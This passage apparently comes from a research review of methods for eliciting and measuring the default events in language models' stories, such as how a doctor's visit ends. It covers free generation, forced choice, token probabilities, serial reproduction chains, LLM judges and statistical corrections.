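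Reporting bias also affects the steps within a routine. Sancheti and Rudinger describe it as an obstacle to learning scripts from text, because writers leave out many events that they rely on readers to fill in. This is one reason researchers have paid people to write out every step, as in DeScript.

A language model doesn't have to copy the frequencies of events in its training text, because it can also learn from instructions, leaflets and general statements about what usually happens, and generalise from similar situations. Shwartz and Choi (2020) tested how far this helps in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* They found that pretrained models estimated the plausibility of common but rarely mentioned actions, outcomes and properties better than direct extraction from text did. But the models also overestimated very rare ones, amplifying a bias already present in the text.

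A model's stories may have a high rate of serious illness for at least two reasons. The model may overestimate how often patients are seriously ill, or it may have learned, correctly, that stories about doctors tend to involve serious illness. One way to tell these apart is to ask the same model how doctor's visits usually end. If its answer is reasonable, the high rate more likely comes from how it writes stories.

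### What instruction tuning changes

Instruction tuning is post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. It might also bring the model's probabilities closer to people's judgements, since people choose or write the examples. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) tested this by comparing three models before and after tuning, using sentence pairs like those in the 2023 study. The table gives the share of pairs in which each version gave the plausible sentence the higher probability.

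| Less plausible sentence | People | Mistral | Falcon | MPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laptop bought the teacher | 1.00 | .95 → .93 | .97 → .94 | .93 → .93 |
| The boy tutored the nanny | .95 | .82 → .73 | .79 → .74 | .71 → .71 |
| The actor won the battle | .99 | .91 → .93 | .92 → .91 | .93 → .93 |

Tuning mostly made little difference. The largest change was a drop in Mistral's accuracy on pairs like the nanny and the boy, from .82 to .73.

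Asking a model which sentence is more plausible gives different results from reading off its probabilities. When Kauf and colleagues asked this about the same pairs, the tuned Mistral was right about 84% of the time, compared with 63% for the base model. With another wording of the question, the tuned model was right only half the time, no better than guessing. Falcon and MPT performed at chance with every wording. A researcher could therefore conclude that tuning made Mistral better or worse at judging plausibility, depending on the method. All three models were small, with 7 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), and larger ones may be less sensitive to wording.

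The same paper reports a more encouraging result, that models usually adjust to unusual events already stated in the text. "The girl had a little beak" is strange on its own, but makes sense if the previous sentence says she dressed up as a canary for Halloween. In at least 93% of such items, the earlier sentence raised the probability of the odd word, and tuning hardly affected this. This fits Minsky's idea that a default should give way to better information fairly well, but the result may not hold for stories, which are much longer than two sentences.

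Even a perfect ranking doesn't show how strongly a model favours its first choice. Suppose three endings have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and tuning changes them to 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03. The ranking is unchanged, but the first ending now appears in nine stories out of ten instead of five. Tuning can narrow outputs considerably. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), ten answers to a question fell into an average of 9.3 groups for a base model and 3.6 for its tuned version.

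### Newer models

Models have improved so much since GPT-2 that researchers now sometimes use them as a source of scripts. *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* (2025) used ten runs of GPT-4o-mini to get the daily routine of an average person, grouped descriptions of the same event, and took the most common order as the standard one. This is a sensible way to find out what the model usually lists, but checking whether people would list the same events requires norms collected from people.

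In *STRIVE*, Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2026) gave newer models a harder task. For each of 60 verbs, a model had to write four sentences that differed only in who was acting and ranged from clearly plausible to clearly implausible. For "catch", the sentences described someone catching a soccer ball with their hands on a soccer field. A goalie is clearly plausible, a referee somewhat plausible, a hockey player somewhat implausible and a ballerina clearly implausible.

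GPT-5.1 judged such sentences about as well as a person. Eight students rated 120 sentences, and the model agreed with them as closely as they agreed with one another (a kappa of .53 in both cases, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The "somewhat implausible" sentences were the hardest, and the best model classified only 57% of them correctly. The students also disagreed most about these, so some of the errors probably come from unclear cases rather than missing knowledge.

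Writing the sentences was harder than judging them. On the first attempt, all four sentences had the intended plausibility in 52% of GPT-5.1's sets and 43% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. After up to three rounds of feedback, these figures rose to 87% and 89%. Baghel and colleagues also required a suitable scene and four characters who would look different in a picture. Only 28% of each model's first attempts met all these requirements, but about 75% did after feedback.

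These figures come from GPT-5.1 acting as the judge. A second judge, Qwen3-30B, passed 52% of GPT-5.1's first attempts but only 42% of the versions revised with feedback. Qwen3-30B agreed less well with people than GPT-5.1 did, so its results deserve less weight, but some of the improvement may have come from revising to suit the first judge. The figures may also understate what current systems can do, because the researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning for the writing task and both companies have since released stronger models.

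Still, the gap between judging and writing matters for stories. A user who wants a believable but slightly unusual visit to the doctor is asking for an event near the middle of this scale. A model may recognise such an event but have trouble producing one at the first attempt.

### Sentences that leave something open

A model could also have learned what usually happens but fail to detect that a text has left something open. In *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?*, Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle (2024) tested this with DUST, a collection of 2,123 underspecified English sentences, each paired with a more specific version. For example, "Don't spend too much" is paired with "Don't spend too much cash".

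In the first experiment, a prompt labelled one sentence of each pair as underspecified and the other as more specified. The researchers tested whether a model assigned the text a higher probability when the labels were correct than when they were swapped. Mistral did in 74% of cases, Llama 2 in 65% and GPT-2 in 53%, where chance would give 50%. So Mistral and Llama 2 could distinguish the sentences to some extent when the prompt mentioned the difference.

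The second experiment tested the models without mentioning underspecification. "Danny looked at Andrei with a telescope" could mean that either man had the telescope, while "Danny looked at Andrei, who had a telescope" has only one meaning. Wildenburg and colleagues added a continuation for each reading, such as "That is, Andrei had a telescope", and measured how strongly the models preferred one continuation to the other. The preference should be weaker when the sentence allows both readings, but it wasn't significantly weaker in any of the models.

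One explanation is that the models settle on a default reading of the open sentence and treat it as specific. But they also did poorly with the specific sentences. Without connecting words such as "That is", only one model chose the right continuation significantly more often than chance. If a model can't identify who has the telescope when the sentence makes it clear, its preferences about the open sentence are hard to interpret. People often have a preferred reading of open sentences too, and the experiment included no human participants for comparison.

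The consequences of settling on one reading also depend on the task. Wildenburg and colleagues imagine somebody asking a virtual assistant "Can I hang the painting with the cup?" The answer may be yes if the cup is part of the picture, but it should be no if the person plans to use the cup to hang it, so the assistant would do better to ask which is meant. But when somebody requests a story about a visit to the doctor, the model can reasonably choose an ending without asking.

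## How can a model's default events be drawn out?

The most direct way to find out how a model ends a story about a visit to the doctor is to request the story many times and read the endings. Researchers can also have the model choose endings from a list, read the probabilities of its next words, ask it how likely each ending is, or pass a story through it repeatedly until the result no longer depends on the first version. The same model may seem to have different defaults depending on the method.

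### Generating freely

Researchers can send a request exactly as a user would, so the outputs are the ones users get. The share of stories with each ending then estimates the event prior p(z | x) directly. The main drawback is that rare endings take many stories to find, and someone has to read or classify every story. An ending with a probability of 1 in 1,000 will be missing from a batch of 100 stories about 90% of the time.

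Kwon and Zou wrote 36 opening phrases without a topic, such as "Actually,", "Let's break this down." and "This article presents,", and some that consisted only of punctuation. Each of 16 models wrote 16,000 continuations of these phrases, for a total of 256,000 texts. Another language model labelled each text with a subject.

They also left out the chat template, the hidden formatting that marks which words come from the user and which from the assistant. With the template, a model given "Let's think step by step." would often respond with a question about what the user wanted to think about, which reveals little about what the model would write on its own.

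The model families differed in which subjects they chose and in what they wrote about them. DeepSeek models wrote about religion in 4.6% of their texts, and GPT-OSS models in fewer than 0.05%. When the subject was literature, Llama models often wrote fantasy, while GPT-OSS models produced almost no fantasy, romance or short stories. Models from the same family were mostly alike. A simple classifier could identify the family from a single text 80% of the time, but the individual model only 50%.

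Leaving out the template makes a model's answers less like what users see. Kwon and Zou had 14 models answer "Write a metaphor about time." 50 times each. With the template, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Without it, answers also compared time to a mirror, an architect, a currency or a shadow. A study of a product's defaults should therefore keep the template, and a second run without it can show how much of the narrowing comes from the template.

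Even these phrases had some effect on the topic. Mathematics and programming were common after conversational openings and bare punctuation, while phrases like "This article presents" led to more medicine and biology. Phrases of the same style gave similar results. The frequencies are also weak evidence of ability, since GPT-OSS models hardly ever wrote about law but don't necessarily do worse on legal tests.

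Prompts without a topic are of limited use for studying default events. Few of the 256,000 texts will describe a visit to the doctor, and fewer still will have an ending to count. Researchers studying a particular situation have to name it in the prompt and leave the rest open.

### Choosing from a list

Stories are hard to compare because they differ in many ways, but a forced-choice study gives every model the same options. For *Style over Story* (2025), Jung, Choi and colleagues wrote 200 short requirements for a story, 50 each about events, characters, setting and style. They asked six commercial models to plan a story by selecting requirements and justifying their choices. In the main version, the models picked 20 from the full list, which appeared in a new random order each time and without the four category headings.

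Across 2,880 runs of this version, the models chose style requirements 1.78 times as often as event requirements and setting requirements 1.28 times as often. They chose character requirements about as often as event requirements. In a list of 20, that is about seven for style, five for setting and four each for events and characters, compared with five of each by chance. When the instructions emphasised creativity, the models chose 19% fewer event requirements and 36% more setting requirements than with basic instructions, but about as many style requirements.

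The result depends considerably on how researchers present the options. In one pair of conditions, models chose five requirements for each of the four elements, either in separate requests or all in one. Combining the requests lowered the share of one category, "epistemological transformation", by about 21 percentage points. The full set of 8,820 runs was large enough to detect such effects, but a smaller study with one fixed list could easily mistake them for the models' preferences.

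Choosing also differs from writing, because a model that prioritizes tone still has to put events in its story, and they may be the same few every time. Jung and colleagues therefore make claims only about selection. Forced choice also can't reveal an ending that isn't on the list. It works best after free generation, when researchers already know which endings occur and want to know how the model ranks them.

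In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told seven models to choose at random from lists of options meant to be equally good. They repeated each item 50 times and scored the spread of the answers from 0 (always the same option) to 1 (all options equally often). On the text items, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.11 in English and 0.09 in Chinese, so it nearly always gave the same answer to a given item. Kimi K2.5 scored 0.78 in English but only 0.18 in Chinese, so testing it only in English would have missed how little its answers varied in Chinese.

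### Reading token probabilities

Researchers can sometimes read the model's probabilities directly instead of generating hundreds of stories. They might give it the opening "The doctor looked up from the test results and said they were" and compare the probabilities of "fine" and "worrying" as the next word. A single pass through the model gives both probabilities, as well as those of words that would almost never appear in a sample.

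The difficulty is that an ending can take many forms. The probability of a harmless result is

p(z | x) = Σ p(y | x), where the sum runs over every story y in which the result is harmless.

Nobody can list all those stories, so researchers compare a few words after an opening they wrote. That opening fills some slots in advance. In the example, the patient has already had tests and the doctor has looked at the results. Without that opening, the model might have written about a patient who goes home with a bandage.

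Token probabilities are more useful when the answer is a single word or letter. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026), the request was to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls. To see whether a higher temperature could help, Jang and colleagues looked at the scores behind the model's answers. By the formula for temperature, the odds between two tokens are

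p(a) / p(b) = exp((s(a) − s(b)) / T).

On some tasks, the scores of the top two answers differed by more than 14. A gap of 14 makes the first answer about 1.2 million times as likely as the second at temperature 1, and about 1,100 times as likely at temperature 2, the highest OpenAI allowed. A 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, which would make almost any longer text unreadable.

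The scores for A and B can show whether B had a probability of one in a thousand or one in a million, which a user who got A every time couldn't tell from the answers alone. Scores aren't always available, though, as Hong and colleagues found with GPT-4. A huge gap between the scores of two letters also doesn't imply an equal gap between the probabilities of two story endings, because the model reaches an ending through hundreds of smaller choices.

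### Asking the model for its probabilities

Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could describe a 70/30 split but failed to produce it. When they asked for the distribution in one reply, it gave 0.70 and 0.30. When they asked for one answer per call, using seven target distributions, it gave the same option in over 94% of calls. In one task it was supposed to answer 1 half the time and 5 half the time. It avoided 2, 3 and 4 as instructed, but answered 1 every time.

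They also asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, with no other instructions. The table covers 200 calls to each model at temperature 1.

| Model | Favourite number | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% |

When told not to pick 42, its usual answer, GPT-4o picked 37 in 52% of calls, so the ban only shifted the repetition to another number. GPT-5.4 was much less repetitive than the other models. With a 70/30 target, it gave the 70% answer 77% of the time. But it did badly on some other targets, so a newer model isn't necessarily a reliable sampler.

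Post-training seems to make the problem worse. Jang and colleagues measured the share of answers that would have to change to match the target. For OLMo 2, whose developers released every training stage, this share rose from 24% after pretraining to 32% after training on example answers, 41% after training on preference data and 44% after training with rewards. Qwen2.5 did no worse after further pretraining on trillions of tokens without instructions, but did much worse after instruction tuning.

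The request in these tasks stated the target, so describing it took little more than repeating it, which makes the contrast between describing and sampling less surprising than it may sound. Jang and colleagues' test with American opinion surveys is better evidence of the contrast, because the model had to supply the numbers. When GPT-4o estimated how the public had answered 100 questions, about 22% of its estimated answers would have had to change to match the survey. The figure was 46% when it answered as 100 fictional respondents, one at a time.

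GPT-4o answered each repeated combination of fictional respondent and question 50 times, and for 57% of these combinations it gave the same answer every time. A real person would also mostly repeat an answer, but each fictional respondent consisted of only six facts, such as age and party, and real people who share those facts disagree with one another.

This evidence doesn't show that a description is a good measure of a model's defaults. Jang and colleagues compared the descriptions with stated targets and surveys of people, not with what the model itself would produce. A model asked about its own stories has to predict them, and it may predict varied endings but write the same one every time a user requests a story.

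In Jang and colleagues' tests, when a model gave 20 answers in one reply, the list matched the targets well. But the model put the answers in nearly the same order each time, alternating heads and tails, for example. It was composing a list with the right proportions, so 20 endings in one reply aren't equivalent to 20 separate stories.

Stated probabilities can also be repeatable without being right. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), Huang, Diggans and colleagues asked nine models for probabilities of where a traveller would fly, out of 300 American airports. Each model's top destinations settled after a few repetitions, but they differed from model to model. Switching between Llama models of different sizes changed the probabilities more than changing the traveller's details or the season within a single model. One model's distribution is therefore a poor guide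 to another's, even in the same family.

### Asking what the model has assumed

A model could also list its assumptions, which would reveal its defaults without counting, but only if it detects that the request leaves something out. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, tested three research agents, which search the web in several steps and write a long answer with sources.

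Wen and colleagues collected questions that three junior researchers had asked an agent and then had to reword, to learn what people tend to leave out. The first versions mostly lacked precise technical terms, preferences about the answer, or limits such as a time or place. Wen and colleagues removed the same kinds of information from the questions in three existing tests. They then checked whether each agent asked the user about the gap, stated an assumption and continued, or did not acknowledge the gap. The table gives the range across the three tests when the questions lacked all these details.

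| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

The answers were still well sourced, but they often addressed a different question. One user asked about an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the operation was missing from the question, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding from the lungs and airways. It had filled in the missing detail with a default, and nothing in the citations showed this. On one test, DR Tulu's average score for covering what the user wanted fell from 0.79 to 0.29.

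Failing to mention a gap isn't always a mistake, because some of the gaps were harmless. For example, DR Tulu answered a question about a skin disease equally well without the words "moderate-to-severe". In three of four conditions, agents that stated an assumption lost more quality than agents that seemed unaware of the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may mainly recognise the gaps that are hardest to fill, which would make the comparison unfair to the agents that noticed.

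The agents' searches may be more informative than their stated assumptions. When details were missing, the agents used more search terms that did not come from the question, their earlier searches or the documents they had found. They probably drew these terms from their training. A researcher could collect these terms to see which period, place or illness an agent tends to supply.

Asking a model directly what a request leaves open might work better than waiting for the model to mention it. Wildenburg and colleagues' results suggest this, since Mistral could often identify underspecified sentences when the prompt mentioned underspecification. But a model that can list the gaps when asked may still miss them when it writes the story.

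### Passing a story along a chain

The remaining method is serial reproduction, which the psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced in 1932 to study how memories change in retelling. One person reads or hears something and reproduces it, the next person works from that reproduction, and so on, as in the game of Telephone. If the original story has customers paying before they eat, somebody along the chain may move the payment to the end. The next person never sees the original, so the change is likely to stay.

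People's expectations affect what they pass on. *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction* (Meylan, Nair and Griffiths, 2021) gives the example of a listener who hears something between "I bought a bear at the farmers' market" and "I bought a pear at the farmers' market". The sound fits "bear" slightly better, but people rarely buy bears at markets. If the listener gives "pear" a prior probability of 0.9 and the sound fits it 0.8 times as well as it fits "bear", "pear" has a posterior probability of 0.88, and the listener passes on "pear" to the next person.

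Under certain conditions, a long enough chain reveals the participants' expectations alone. Let h be what a person concludes and d the evidence that person receives. Each person draws a conclusion from

p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) p(h)

and then produces new evidence for the next person from p(d | h). Griffiths and Kalish showed in 2007 that such a chain settles on the prior, p(h). If one person's conclusions already follow the prior, then the evidence follows p(d) = Σ p(d | h) p(h), and the next person's conclusions follow

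Σ p(h | d) p(d) = Σ p(d, h) = p(h), where the sums run over all possible evidence d.

Once the chain reaches the prior, it stays there. It will get there from any starting point if every conclusion can eventually lead to every other one and the chain doesn't just cycle.

Suppose readers expect 70% of stories about a doctor's visit to end with harmless results and 30% with a serious illness. Each reader gets a note that names the right ending 80% of the time, decides how the story ended, and writes a note for the next reader. If the first story ended with a serious illness, the probability that a reader settles on a harmless result is 0.48 for the first reader, 0.63 for the second, 0.68 for the third and 0.69 for the fourth. If it ended harmlessly, the probabilities for the first three readers are 0.80, 0.73 and 0.71. The probability approaches 0.70, the readers' prior, whichever way the original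 story ended.

### Chains with language models

Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*, were among the first to try this on a language model. They repeatedly hid a random word of a sentence and had BERT fill it in, until the sentence no longer depended on the original. In the 5,000 sentences they collected this way, the words' frequency ranks correlated at .75 with those in BERT's training text, although BERT produced slightly more nouns and fewer verbs than the training text contains. It also produced some sentences that a person would be unlikely to write, such as "She grew up with three sisters and ten sisters."

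The chains sometimes got stuck. Once a sentence contained "Papua New Guinea", BERT was unlikely to change any one of the three words while the other two remained. Some sentences stayed the same for 5,000 rounds. Yamakoshi and colleagues therefore gave each chain a small chance of restarting from blanks in every round. They discarded the first 1,000 rounds and then kept one sentence in every 500 rounds.

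Zhu and Griffiths (2024) applied the idea to GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. "In-context" means that the model works from the prompt, with no further training. In one task, GPT-4 received a man's current age and predicted his total lifespan. A computer then picked a random age between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and GPT-4 made a new prediction for a man of that age. For each task, the researchers ran 100 chains of 12 steps at temperature 1.

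The chains seemed to settle within 1 to 11 steps, depending on the task. GPT-4's most common answers matched those from earlier chains run with people for lifespans, film earnings, baking times and three other quantities. For the reigns of pharaohs, the rest of the distribution differed, and GPT-4 was more accurate because people tend to overestimate how long pharaohs reigned. The match is approximate because Zhu and Griffiths had the human results only as graphs and compared them by eye.

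They also tested whether the chain's prior from one task, about causes and effects, could explain other judgements that GPT-4 made. It did only slightly better than a uniform prior, which treats all values as equally likely. For causes that produce an effect, the correlation with GPT-4's judgements was .86 using the chain's prior and .85 using the uniform prior. For causes that prevent an effect, the correlations were .79 and .72, but the chain's prior had marginally higher error.

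### What can go wrong in a chain

Zhu and Griffiths say their key assumption is that the model draws its answers roughly as a Bayesian learner would. In the example with the notes, the chain doesn't recover the 70% prior for harmless endings if each reader always picks the more probable ending instead of drawing one at random. If the notes are right 80% of the time, the readers believe them, and in the long run half of the chain's endings are harmless. If the notes are right 60% of the time, the readers conclude that the result was harmless regardless of the note, so all of the endings are harmless.

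Jang and colleagues' experiments show that tuned models often behave like these readers, so a chain may make a mild preference look absolute. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) uses Zhu and Griffiths's coin-flip task to test whether a model samples its answers or chooses them deterministically. Researchers should run this test before treating a chain's result as a prior.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) reports a more general problem. Suppose a model is given ten coin flips, predicts the next one, and then treats its prediction as the eleventh flip. That prediction adds no information about the coin, so the model's later predictions shouldn't change on average. This is the martingale property, which a Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the data doesn't matter. Falck and colleagues found violations in three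 experiments and concluded that in-context learning isn't Bayesian. An approximately Bayesian model could still give useful chains, but the proof no longer guarantees that they converge to its prior.

The evidence passed between steps is another weak point. In the lifespan task, the computer picked the next age from a simple formula, and the result holds only if the model's guesses are based on roughly the same formula. No comparable formula exists for how a summary depends on a story. If summaries always leave out the bill, the next story's bill comes from the model's defaults, but a diagnosis that every summary mentions may never change.

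More recent experiments with chains have mostly studied how text changes as models pass it on. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, had models repeatedly rephrase sentences or translate them back and forth. Some chains ended up repeating a small set of sentences, while others were still producing new ones when the experiment stopped. The outcome depended on the temperature and the starting sentence. A chain that has settled on a prior should no longer depend on its starting sentence, so these chains may not have settled on one.

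*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports that translation chains with more languages or more models often distorted the text more, so a chain meant to reveal one model's expectations should use only that model. The instructions also matter. To observe the model's own bias, one condition of a telephone game in *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) dropped all demands for accuracy and told the model only to relay the message. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) ran chains of 100 steps and then had people read either the original or the final text, which can reveal whether readers notice the changes.

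For default events, chains are best suited to testing how strongly a model pulls an unusual story back towards the usual one. Researchers could start some chains with a story that ends in a harmless result and others with one that ends in a serious illness, then have the model alternately summarise a story and write a new one from the summary. If the two groups still have different endings after many steps, the chains haven't settled, so neither group's endings show the model's prior.

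### An example: a visit to the doctor

A study could use a single request, such as "Write a short story about a visit to the doctor." Before generating anything, the researchers should list the slots they care about, such as who the doctor is, why the patient came, what the doctor finds and how the visit ends. Each slot also needs a value for "not stated".

The wording should leave all of these slots open. "A memorable visit" implies that something unusual happened, and "a check-up" suggests that the patient isn't ill. The word "story" isn't neutral either, as Bower and colleagues learned from their students, so a separate set of requests should replace the story with a list of what happens at the doctor's.

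One wording of a request isn't enough to identify a model's general defaults, because its answers can depend on the phrasing. Jang and colleagues had four small models answer five open-ended survey questions, including which city the respondent lived in. Changing a question's spacing and punctuation barely affected the variety of answers, but paraphrasing it usually increased the variety considerably. Qwen3-8B's answers about cities were about as varied as 1.5 equally likely options with one fixed wording, and about 11 with ten paraphrases. Someone studying default events might therefore write ten paraphrases of a request and keep the results for each one separate. An ending that is common under all ten is a more general default than one that depends on a particular phrase.

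The same applies to languages, since Kimi behaved so differently in English and Chinese. Translating a prompt can accidentally specify a detail that the original left open. The usual Spanish phrase for a visit to the doctor, "una visita al médico", uses a masculine noun, so the Spanish stories may have more male doctors for that reason alone. Native speakers should check each version for such differences.

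Each request should go into a fresh conversation, with any memory of earlier conversations switched off. Otherwise the model may avoid repeating an ending, or carry one over from the previous story. With ten wordings, three languages and 50 stories for each combination, the study would collect 1,500 stories per model. The researchers should keep refusals and clarifying questions, because discarding them would hide how often the model doesn't fill the slots.

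After reading the stories, the researchers can list the common endings and have the model choose from the list in new conversations, shuffling the order each time. A fixed order can distort the result. On a sample of the opinion questions, just shuffling the answer options brought GPT-4o's pooled answers noticeably closer to the survey. The researchers can also ask the model what percentage of real visits end each way. If the developer provides token probabilities, they can use them to compare endings after a few fixed openings.

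For every output, researchers need to record the exact model version, the date, the temperature and other sampling settings, whether reasoning was on, and the full system prompt, even if it is empty. It is worth comparing outputs produced with an empty system prompt to those produced with the one a product uses. In a public app, the system prompt is usually hidden and may change without notice, so researchers can only record the app's name, the date and the settings they can see.

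## How are the defaults measured?

Once the study of doctor's visits has produced its 1,500 stories, someone has to read each one and record what happens in it before anyone can count the endings. Researchers call this step coding, and its rules affect every number that follows.

### Turning stories into codes

Some slots, such as who the doctor is or how the visit ends, need only one entry per story. Events take more work, because the coder has to decide where each one starts and which are worth recording.

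Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, gave four open models the request "Write a long story" 500 times each. They used GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to pick out the main events in the 2,000 stories, leaving out descriptions, minor actions and intermediate steps. It found 23,355 events, an average of 9 to 13 per story depending on the model. It then labelled each event as a change in a character's state of mind, in the relations between characters, or in the world around them, and could give an event more than one label. Relations between characters changed in 38% of the events in OLMo's stories and 19% of those in Qwen's.

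These labels make stories with different plots comparable, but they are too broad to identify a default ending. Good news and bad news from a doctor both change the patient's state of mind, so they could get the same label. A study of default events also needs codes specific to the situation being studied.

A coder has to split a story into events before labelling them. *Event Segmentation Applications in Large Language Model Enabled Automated Recall Assessments* (Panela, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and Llama 3 on this task, using three passages of about 1,500 words from Trevor Noah's memoir *Born a Crime*. Twenty people marked where one large event ended and the next began, and each model did the same 20 times at each of three temperatures. At temperatures 0 and 0.5, GPT-4 found about as many boundaries as people did, and individual people generally agreed with it more than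 with one another. GPT-4 at temperature 1 and Llama 3 at every temperature found more boundaries than people did. A model used for coding should therefore run at a low temperature, even if the stories were generated at a high one.

In a follow-up, 11 other people judged marks at GPT-4's boundaries and at points near the middle of events. They confidently accepted the boundaries, but on average they neither accepted nor rejected the mid-event marks. People may therefore have accepted GPT-4's boundaries partly because they tend to go along with a mark that is already there.

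To measure order, a researcher can number the events of the usual script and see how often a story moves forwards or backwards through them. *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* did this with 1,100 people's accounts of Cinderella and of a daily routine. A classifier assigned each sentence-like unit to one of 8 events for Cinderella or 11 for the routine, and was right over 80% of the time, compared with about 10% by chance. A simple score is

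order = (forward moves − backward moves) / all moves.

A story that goes through events 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4 makes three forward moves and one backward move, so it scores 0.5.

A general measure of text similarity would be a poor substitute for these event codes. "Cinderella wears rags" and "Cinderella wears a ballgown" belong to different parts of the story, but their similarity was about 0.75, where 1 is the maximum. The ballgown sentence and "A carriage made of food" describe neighbouring events, but their similarity was only about 0.25.

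Measuring only the order of events can also miss similarities, because two stories can have different orders and much the same plot. In *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026), several models continued the same opening. The order of the plot steps sometimes varied, but all five of DeepSeek's continuations went from lost memory through new information and growing conflict to a battle.

### Checking the judge

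Reading thousands of stories takes people a long time, so many studies use a language model as the coder, or "judge", and have people check a sample. Jung, Kim and colleagues showed three people 408 highlighted passages from 30 of OLMo's stories. The judge had picked 270 as main events, and the other 138 were decoys from the rest of the text. A majority accepted 92% of the judge's events, 5% of the decoys that were plainly background, and 29% of the decoys that described minor actions. Without decoys, people who accepted every passage would make the judge look perfect.

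The judge's labels agreed with those of individual people about as well as people agreed with one another, or slightly better (kappas of 0.59 to 0.71, compared with 0.55 to 0.59). But these figures cover only the 175 events that all three people accepted, which were probably the clearest and all came from one model's stories. The judge was also less consistent in locating events in the text than in labelling them. Across repeated runs on the same stories, it chose exactly the same passages only about 71% of the time.

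A good result with one coding scheme doesn't guarantee a good result with another. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, reports that correlations between models' and people's annotations of stories are typically low to moderate. Testing several judges before choosing one is sensible. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026), people labelled 400 passages for things like agency and setting. The researchers compared three models against these labels before having one of them, Gemma 4, label 25,000 passages.

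A judge also has defaults. If a story mentions only "Dr. Lee" and never uses a pronoun, the judge may still record Dr. Lee as a man. The study would then attribute the judge's default to the model that wrote the story. Researchers can check for this by removing the pronouns from some stories and counting how often the judge answers "not stated".

### An invented example: 200 doctors

Suppose a model writes 200 stories from the same request, and the doctor is a man in 150 and a woman in 50. The estimated probability of a male doctor is p = 150/200 = 0.75, so a male doctor is the default.

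Another 200 stories would probably give a slightly different share. A 95% Wilson interval, which shows how precise the estimate is, has the limits

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where n is the number of stories and z is 1.96. Here it runs from about 0.69 to 0.80. With 15 male doctors in 20 stories, the share would be the same but the interval would run from 0.53 to 0.89. The Wilson interval also gives sensible results for events that never occur. If no patient dies in 200 stories, it runs from 0 to about 0.02, while the simpler textbook formula gives an interval of zero width.

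The interval only covers the luck of the draw. It doesn't include the effect of rewording the request.

Entropy measures how varied the values are:

H = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), where the sum runs over every value z of the slot.

For the doctors, H is 0.81 bits. It would be 0 if every doctor were a man and 1 bit if men and women were equally common. Raising 2 to the power H gives about 1.75, so the slot is as varied as one with 1.75 equally likely options.

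Entropy is more informative for slots with many values. Suppose two models both give the patient a headache in half their stories. If the first divides the rest equally between two other complaints, its entropy is 1.5 bits. If the second divides them equally among ten, its entropy is about 2.7 bits. The default and its probability are the same, but the second model's complaints are more varied. Entropy doesn't show which value is favoured, though. A split of 150 women and 50 men would also give 0.81 bits.

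For that, we need to compare the shares with a reference distribution r. A common measure is

D = ½ Σ |p(z) − r(z)|.

If 60% of the doctors in the reference are men, D is 0.15. This means 15% of the model's stories, or 30 of the 200, would need a doctor of a different gender to match the reference. The reference share of 0.60 is outside the interval from 0.69 to 0.80, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

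D counts every change of value equally. If a slot's values have an order, such as harmless, mild and serious, the size of the change may also matter, and the Wasserstein-1 distance accounts for it. If adjacent values are one step apart, moving 10% of stories from harmless to mild adds 0.1 to this distance, while moving them from harmless to serious adds 0.2. D would be 0.1 in both cases.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

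The example has so far assumed that the coding is right. Suppose instead that a judge found the 150 male doctors, and people then checked its coding on 100 stories with a male doctor and 100 with a female doctor. The judge recorded a man in 98 of the first group and 20 of the second, perhaps because some of the stories with a female doctor mentioned her gender only once.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that dates from 1978. Let q₁ be the share of male doctors that the judge records as men and q₀ the share of female doctors that it records as women. The corrected share is then

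θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

With q₁ = 0.98 and q₀ = 0.80, the share falls from 0.75 to about 0.71. The interval must also allow for uncertainty about the judge's error rates, and by Lee and colleagues' formula it is now about 0.61 to 0.79. The reference share of 0.60 is barely outside that interval, so the evidence for a gap is much weaker than it looked.

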